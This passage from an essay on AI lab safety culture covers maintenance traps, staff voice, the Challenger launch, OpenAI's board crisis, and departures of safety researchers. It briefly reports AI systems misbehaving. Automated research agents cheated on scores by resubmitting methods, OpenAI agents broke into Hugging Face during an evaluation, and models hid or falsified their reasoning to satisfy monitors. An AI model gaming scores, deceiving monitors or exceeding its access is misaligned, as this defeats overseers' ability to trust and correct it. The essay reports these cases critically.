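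Shared fear seems to have helped at Lima, but it came after two years in which managers had paid for upkeep and let costs rise. People also hadn't needed to fear closure to know what was wrong. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. For eight years its members had known about the problem and how to solve it, but they had believed that there was no time and that it was outside their control.

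### Upkeep at a lab

A lab's safety teams depend on things that wear out, even though a lab has no pumps. The entries below are judgements about what maintaining those things would involve.

| Upkeep | What a team saves by skipping it | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | Days spent revising tests for a new model | The tests become too easy, or bugs distort the scores |
| Monitoring | Hours spent sorting false alarms and adjusting filters | Alarms pile up until staff stop reading them |
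| Incident review | A meeting about a safeguard that failed in-house | The next model gets past the same safeguard |
| Documentation | An afternoon of writing | Only one person can run the test software |

The evaluator from the first section may already be in the trap. If somebody had repaired and documented the test software after the last launch, she might need one day instead of four to explain her odd result. She may be short of time this week because a team that worked every evening months ago, and was proud to have finished, left that work undone.

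Labs also meet all three conditions under which Repenning and Sterman expect the trap to be worst: a long delay before improvement brings results, many other changes in the meantime, and people and equipment that are always in use. A better test environment might not prove useful until a dangerous model arrives. By then the lab will have changed its models, its tools and many of its staff, and perhaps nobody will connect the result with an afternoon's work a year earlier.

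A lab is worse off than a factory in one respect. When a production line decays, it makes fewer good parts, and the decline shows once somebody counts them. An out-of-date safety test runs as fast as a good one and still produces a score. If a lab counts finished tests, its safety team's output could appear to stay at 40 for years while the number of dangers the team would catch falls by 5% a month. The lab's figures would never show the drop below 32 that at least alerts the factory.

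Staff who fear a catastrophe have one more reason to make time for upkeep than the carmaker's engineers had. But upkeep, like investigating odd results, competes with scheduled tests for their time, and a repair rarely has a deadline or anyone waiting for it.

### Can AI do the upkeep?

The obvious way to save time in 2026 is to have AI do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can already measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results. A separate program scored every attempt and disqualified any that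 damaged the model's general abilities. It also kept one test hidden from the agents, and on all ten problems their top method improved the score on that test too.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each contributing ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

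In an early trial on a much larger system, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. If results like these hold up, such agents could free a great deal of researchers' time.

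But the $4 doesn't include the cost of processors. Each attempt takes about half an hour of training, so 150 attempts take about 75 hours on a high-end AI chip. The agents save people's time by using computing power, and the evaluator is short of both.

They also depend on other people's upkeep. An agent can improve a score only if a good test exists, and Chen and colleagues say that people must keep adapting the tests as models become more capable. New or rare dangers have no test. Somebody also has to watch the agents, because 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. An AI monitor caught these attempts, and none became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating.

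One part of the design does address a cause of the trap. A method couldn't get a score until the agent had written a short paper on it and a monitor had checked the paper against the code. The agents couldn't skip this step the way the carmaker's engineers could skip the shared library when they were busy. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read each other's results, the score on sycophancy dropped from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they tried this only once.

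Work that no test can settle is a harder problem. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a lab confident in a model that isn't safe. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, as the evaluator must, is closer to this kind of work. Agents might check the software for ordinary bugs overnight, which would help, but she would still need time to decide whether to believe their answer.

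### Where the saved time went

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a mid-sized software firm used AI tools. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

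The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to the tools. Because there were also more developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated review rose from 19% of changes to 84%.

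For every 100 changes made before the target, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. They were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many went in without review.

With the tools, developers did more of their work outside normal hours, up from 7% of activity to 11%. Routine maintenance, such as tests and documentation, grew about as fast as everything else. That counts in the company's favour, since a firm deep in the trap would have let maintenance shrink. But most of the time saved went into making more changes, because the company was measuring how many changes developers made.

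Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of code changes, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They couldn't rule out a slow one, because counting undone changes misses security problems and code that is hard to maintain. A team would have an equally good record in the first months after cutting upkeep.

An earlier study of open-source projects found something closer to the trap. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues report that projects sped up after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, but the gain vanished after two months, while their code became 25.1% more complex. The added complexity can't fully explain the lost speed, since they estimate that the code's complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain.

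Human review is becoming less common in AI research too, at least in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, though weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

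The invented team's time for odd results depends on its output target. Suppose AI tools double its capability to 2, and upkeep, which now includes checking the AI's work, takes 8 hours for every 32 units of output. If the team kept its output at 32, it would spend 16 hours a week on work and 8 on upkeep, leaving 16 for odd results. If it used the whole week to produce as much as it could, it would make about 53 units, with about 27 hours of work and 13 of upkeep, leaving no time for odd results.

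If managers see that the team can now do in 32 hours what used to take 64, and make that the target, the team needs 16 hours for upkeep but has only 8. Convinced people would probably make up the other 8 in the evenings for as long as they could. They would then be working 48 hours a week, even though their tools were twice as good as before. To get the 16 spare hours instead, they would have to persuade whoever sets the target to leave it at the old 32 hours' worth of work.

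## Staff advocacy and who has the power to stop

When a team asks its managers to leave a target alone, or the evaluator asks for four more days, they are using what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. In 1970 he described two ways people can respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can object from inside to try to fix it (voice). Loyal members object for longer before they leave, and leaders have more reason to listen to someone who could leave.

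Hirschman noticed that loyal members of an organisation capable of great public harm may stay because they think things would be even worse without them, and that this belief grows stronger as the organisation declines. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe has the same reason to stay. If her managers know this, they needn't worry much that she will resign, so her conviction could make her objections easier to ignore.

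Hirschman also described officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters and discounted their objections as predictable. A safety researcher known for fearing AI could be discounted in the same way.

### From speaking up to silence

People who speak up and see no result may eventually stop. Morrison and Milliken argue in *Organizational silence* (2000) that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to keep quiet about potential problems. They treat this silence as collective, developing as employees make sense of their situation together. In *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their research, they describe two beliefs behind it: that speaking up will bring trouble, and that it won't make any difference.

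For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, 85% of them had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common reason was fear that others would label them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would change nothing ranked third, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. Staff at a lab can therefore stay silent even if no manager ever punishes anyone.

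The 85% includes people who kept quiet once but may have spoken up many other times. Some of the issues, such as pay and quarrels with colleagues, also have little in common with a dangerous model. But the nurses who stopped suggesting improvements because nobody seemed to listen had also concluded that speaking up was futile, even though they cared a great deal about their patients.

A simple model shows how far conviction could keep people talking. Suppose the evaluator speaks up when

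*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance she thinks she has of changing the decision, *B* is how much the change would matter to her, and *c* is what speaking costs her in awkwardness or damage to her career. Conviction raises *B*, but she learns *p* from experience. If she starts with no idea whether managers will listen, a standard rule for revising such estimates puts *p* at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* warnings that changed nothing. That is one half at first, one fifth after three warnings and one twentieth after eighteen.

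If *c* is 1, someone for whom *B* is 5 gives three warnings and then stops, because a fourth would be worth no more to her than *c*. Someone more worried, for whom *B* is 20, gives eighteen, but she also stops if nothing changes. Giving the evaluator authority to hold the launch herself raises *p* instead, so even a mildly worried person has good reason to act.

Supporters of conviction can reasonably reply that someone who thinks millions of lives are at stake puts *B* so high that silence never makes sense. On this view, if managers won't listen, staff with strong conviction but no authority will take their warnings outside, to a director, a regulator or a journalist, for example, before they give up. The labs' record since 2023 fits that prediction better than it fits a simple slide into silence, although people who stayed silent left no record to count.

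### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections of each booster. The forecast was for a freezing night, and the engineers feared the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

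The engineers had believed in the hazard for months, and they were short of slack long before they needed the authority to stop the launch. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team's work.

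NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again but didn't persuade them. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died.

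Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night NASA made the engineers show that it wasn't. They had only a few hours to prepare their charts, which focused on flights with damaged seals. One of those flights was on a warm day, so the link with cold looked weak. The commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

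| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. That overstates the case a little, since the commission knew how the story ended when it grouped the flights. It still suggests that the engineers had a strong argument in their own records and too little time to find it.

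Whoever bears the burden of proof therefore needs the slack. If the evaluator must prove that her model is hiding its abilities, the launch goes ahead, because she needs four days and doesn't have them. Even if she were no more suspicious or afraid, the launch would wait while somebody investigated if the product team had to show that the odd result was harmless.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of this story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), including the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers first found O-ring damage in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, found reasons to think the joint had enough safety margin, and recommended more flights. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, until Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers both treated it as normal, though the design had never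 allowed for it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, NASA questioned every engineering claim hard, and the engineers lost the argument because their evidence looked weak by standards they shared with the managers.

Vaughan's account is more convincing about the five years before the launch than about the last night. For most of that time, a right to stop would probably have gone unused, because the people closest to the problem thought the risk was acceptable. But by January 1986 Boisjoly and Thompson no longer thought so, and with a sailor's authority to suspend flights they could have kept *Challenger* on the ground. Fear of catastrophe should keep people uneasy when things are going well, so it would help mainly against the gradual acceptance of risk in the years before.

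### November 2023: OpenAI's staff defeat its board

The clearest display of staff power in the labs' record was a revolt by OpenAI employees against the board, which had the formal authority to stop things. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity came before any duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

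Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned less than a week after his removal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The fact that nine in ten employees signed doesn't show that they cared little about safety. The interim chief executive whom the board appointed said it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review reached a similar conclusion in 2024. The directors had also told staff very little. An employee who feared a catastrophe could have signed because she thought that if OpenAI collapsed, the same researchers would move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee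 them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a very high price, so they could have signed out of conviction or for money.

The staff could block the board's decision because, if they had quit, the board would have had almost no company to govern. They used that power to restore a leader and change the board, but they gained no new right to stop a launch.

### 2024: permission to criticise

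Staff later won more freedom to criticise OpenAI after leaving. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms within days.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. According to The Hill, six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies not to enforce silence about risks and to support open criticism. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*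 adds that they wanted protection from retaliation.

The signatories had no power to block anything, and OpenAI had changed its exit terms before they published. A news story seems to have done more than the organised appeal, probably because it embarrassed OpenAI while the company was trying to hire. Still, Anthropic's later pledge on non-disparagement closely matches what the thirteen signatories asked for. These changes lower *c*, what a person stands to lose by speaking. They do little to raise *p*, because a person who may criticise a launch still has no say in whether it happens.

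### July 2026: a letter the bosses signed

Two years later the signatories were far more numerous and more powerful. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) began as a short statement from frontier lab employees, with 1,171 names in one version and 1,224 according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. They warned that automated AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development.

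The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't call for a pause or ask any company to slow down. That made it easier for people who disagreed about pacing to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

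Both OpenAI and Anthropic quickly supported the idea. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Their support was worth having, but it required little of them, because nothing in the statement obliged either company to change its next launch.

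The statement may have mattered more because of what signatories learned about each other. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the AI lab Thinking Machines, valued it because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Google and OpenAI employees had a similar purpose when they wrote in a letter about military AI that the government's attempt to divide the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An evaluator who knows forty colleagues share her doubts is more likely to refuse to sign off.

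Amodei had the authority to delay an Anthropic model, and he still signed a statement about the competitive pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to be the only one. That is a serious reason not to expect one company to stop for a year, but a poor reason to refuse four days for a re-run, which would barely affect a lab's position against its rivals.

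### October 2026: three dismissals

About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI initially said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

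The three gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had been his job, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think. Balesni said managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had permission for recruiting work, had asked for the access to end, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

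OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covered. It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quotes a social media post in which Balesni claimed the company had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

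Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It may have good reasons not to, including the former employees' privacy. If the three did share secrets improperly, ignoring that could also have hurt safety work, since teams won't pass on sensitive findings to people they don't trust.

The effect on remaining staff depends more on what they believe about the dismissals than on what actually happened. If they think a colleague was dismissed for doing what managers had approved, *c* goes up for everyone who talks to an auditor. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and they ask the company to spell out how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals. Evaluators would have less to fear if they knew exactly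 which documents they may show METR.

Open criticism hasn't disappeared from OpenAI. David Robinson resigned at about the same time and complained that the labs ignored safety engineering from other industries. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam publicly called the core of that critique correct, as thezvi reports. But Achiam was agreeing with a general argument about the industry, which is safer than opposing a particular launch.

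Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and agreed that monitoring needed an industry-wide commitment. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying that the leadership claimed to agree strongly with the letter. The three may therefore have won much of the policy argument, but by then they had lost their jobs, and they had never had the power to stop a model.

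Vaughan's account also seems most relevant to labs in the dispute over monitoring. Researchers check a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If this reasoning reveals a little less with each new model and nothing terrible follows, staff could come to accept the loss, as engineers accepted damaged O-rings. Korbak and colleagues want companies to avoid any development that makes monitoring harder while they depend on monitoring. A firm limit like this would prevent anyone from approving another small loss just because the last one did no visible harm.

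### November 2026: doubts about unreleased models

By late November the doubts had spread well beyond three people. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

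Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these views are. Worried people at both companies were still speaking, but only anonymously.

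An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited delays in training a recent model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. None of this shows that any of Mills's sources could stop the models they were worried about.

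Stopping a model usually means blocking its public release, but a model can also cause harm in internal use. In the debate, some people inside and outside the labs proposed keeping the strongest models for internal use, though Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation and included an unreleased model, so an evaluator with a veto over public release would have had no say over that test.

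### Can scarce researchers stop a launch informally?

Someone could object that formal rights matter little when a company can't easily replace its researchers, because leaders who know their best researchers could leave have to take their fears seriously. The revolt of 2023 is strong evidence for this. Informal power may also work unnoticed, because a manager who expects staff to object can drop a risky plan before they do. Such cases would never appear in the public record, so it probably understates what staff achieve.

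Staff need enough power to change the decision, however. In an invented example, a four-day delay would cost a lab $40 million in lost sales, and losing one evaluator would cost it $5 million in hiring and disruption. Eight evaluators who were certain to resign would match the cost of the delay. If managers thought each was only 20% likely to resign, matching it would take 40 evaluators, because 40 × 0.2 × 5 = 40. Few evaluation teams are that large. Managers also know that hardly anyone would resign over one odd result that may turn out to be a bug.

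In 2023, it was unusually easy for OpenAI's staff to threaten to quit, because Microsoft had a job waiting for each of them, they wanted the same thing, and everyone knew the chief executive had been dismissed. An evaluator who found a suspicious score on a hacking test would have none of these advantages. Most of the company wouldn't have heard about the score by launch day.

People who fear the same catastrophe also want different remedies, which makes it harder to act together. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. That is little more than half the number who demanded Altman's return, when the company was much smaller. The comparison is rough because the 2023 crisis threatened everyone's job, but it suggests that staff can unite more easily to save their company than to slow it down.

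Informal power also doesn't depend on who knows most about a hazard. A famous researcher who designs new models can probably get a meeting with the chief executive, while the evaluator who found the odd result may be two years out of university. She could ask the researcher for help, and a convinced colleague might well give it, but then whether the launch goes ahead depends on whom she happens to know.

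### A policy, a delay or a right

Staff can win three different things when they object, but only one is a lasting power to stop launches.

| What staff win | Example | The evaluator's position at the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | OpenAI drops its non-disparagement terms | She can criticise the launch after she leaves, but can't hold it |
| A delay | A manager gives her four days for one re-run | She has to ask again, and the manager may feel he has already done her a favour |
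| A standing right to stop | A sailor can suspend flights on a carrier | She holds the launch, and somebody else has to make the case for resuming it |

Most of the visible gains by staff and their supporters are policies. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September 2026 follows this pattern. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The team, auditor or committee could pass on a warning that managers had ignored, which would raise *p*. But the milestones don't give an auditor or an employee the right to hold a model.

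Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, that decision stays near the top. Leaders have a sensible reason to keep it there, because a lab might never release anything if every frightened employee had a veto. Suppose each person with a veto has a 1% chance of using it mistakenly at a given launch, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ, which is 97% for a team of three, 37% for a hundred people and close to zero for a thousand.

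So a workable right would belong to a few people close to the tests and last for a limited time. The evaluator might be able to hold any launch for four days on suspicion alone, but she would need the agreement of someone outside the product team to hold it longer. Her managers could review her decision afterwards, as officers did on the carriers, but they couldn't punish her for an honest mistake. For the models that worried Mills's sources, the right would have to cover training and internal use as well as release. The lab would also have to keep some processors free for the re-run, or she would know no more after four days than she did at the start.

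## Departures of safety staff

An evaluator who has no authority to delay a launch and can't persuade anyone else to delay it can still resign. Many safety researchers have left OpenAI since 2024, and a few people have left Anthropic with similar fears. Their public explanations are useful because the writers were worried about where AI was heading, and some described what they had lacked at work.

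If belief in catastrophic risk can replace slack, we would expect researchers who hold it to manage with whatever their lab gives them. Otherwise, we would expect them to run into work they can't finish, and some to leave for that reason. Four departures are documented in enough detail to test this.

### The Superalignment team and its processors

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to control them. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

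This seemed to support the idea that staff who believe in catastrophic AI risk can persuade their leaders to provide slack. Leike was pleased and posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

But the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't promised the Superalignment team all of it. The 20% was also a share of what the company had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who complained that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table uses an invented company with 100 processors to compare three readings that the source mentioned.

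| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% a year, which adds up to 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A little at first and most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The team lasted about ten months, so only the first year matters. If OpenAI had 100 processors that year, it could have kept its promise with twenty of them or with one, depending on how the promise is read. If that number had then doubled every year, even twenty processors would have fallen from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

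Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budgets, but leaders routinely turned the team down. Flex compute is a form of slack, and the evaluator would need it for her re-run.

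In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas. About 25 committed people on an ordinary budget thus produced some research, but less than they had hoped, which suggests that belief and slack are neither perfect substitutes nor perfect complements.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had worsened after the board failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its processors. One source thought the team had been short of processors from the beginning. If so, even a chief scientist who feared superintelligence couldn't get the team as many as it needed.

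The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). His statement is weak evidence against Leike's account, because under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, people could still lose their shares if they criticised the company.

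Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling later ones. That view is defensible, and Kahn's sources may have been partial to a team that had lost an internal argument. The processors may also have done more for safety elsewhere. Still, OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount of computing power for work on controlling later models, and it didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

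At the end of his resignation posts, Leike asked the remaining staff to bring about the cultural change he thought OpenAI needed. They had less authority than he'd had as head of alignment, and he had struggled to get processors even with a published pledge and, for a while, the chief scientist's support.

### Two departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use. In his letter to colleagues, which he later posted as *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), Sharma praises their kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. But he writes that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society, and in the company, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

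Sharma's letter fits the view that conviction isn't enough, because he describes people who care but have trouble acting on their concern. But he doesn't give an example of a decision that went wrong or name the source of the pressure, which could have been a shortage of time, competition with other labs, or ordinary ambition. He had set out the problem more fully in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. Anthropic has promised not to silence its critics, but such agreements can still keep the evidence for their criticism private.

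He had other reasons to leave. He felt he had achieved what he came for, he was worried about several global crises besides AI, and he hoped to study poetry, so more processors probably wouldn't have kept him.

When Coxon resigned that September, he was much more specific about the future than about anything Anthropic had done. He trained new models and wasn't on a safety team. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on his Wall Street Journal interview. By September he believed that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

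In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would eventually make it skip steps in checking its models. His account is evidence of what one insider expected, and it counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. However, he had been there for only four months and might have missed any compromise.

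His comparison of the two labs bears more directly on whether fear changes what a company does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race". If he is right, Anthropic's staff take the risk more seriously than OpenAI's, but the company is no freer to slow down. One researcher's impression can't establish that, but he is one of the few people who have worked on training models at both companies.

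Anthropic did not immediately comment, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted the next day that it had still issued no corporate response. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That promise addresses Coxon's fear more directly than a reply about his character would have. But Coxon doubted whether any company could keep such a promise while its rivals kept going.

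### Robinson and the sprint between launches

David Robinson, who left OpenAI at the start of October 2026, complained about the lack of slack more clearly than any of the others. In his essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next," it was failing to take enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both remarks. Because Robinson didn't accuse anyone of not caring, his account is useful evidence on whether good intentions are enough.

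Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. This would be the reactive stage on Hudson's ladder, in which organizations work on safety after accidents happen.

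OpenAI's approach can reasonably be defended on the grounds that small failures teach a company things it couldn't have worked out in advance, and that the nuclear and aviation industries learned many of their lessons from disasters. This approach works as long as the next failure is small enough to learn from. Robinson answered that labs could hire people who already know those lessons, and that labs were using far less redundancy than a nuclear plant even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than a meltdown.

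That last comparison suggests he cared about more than ordinary engineering. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he also thought the stakes of alignment "could not be higher". Mint reports that he made two demands: labs should draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and before labs build much more capable systems, researchers should find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Both take time, and the second would delay new models until the research succeeded.

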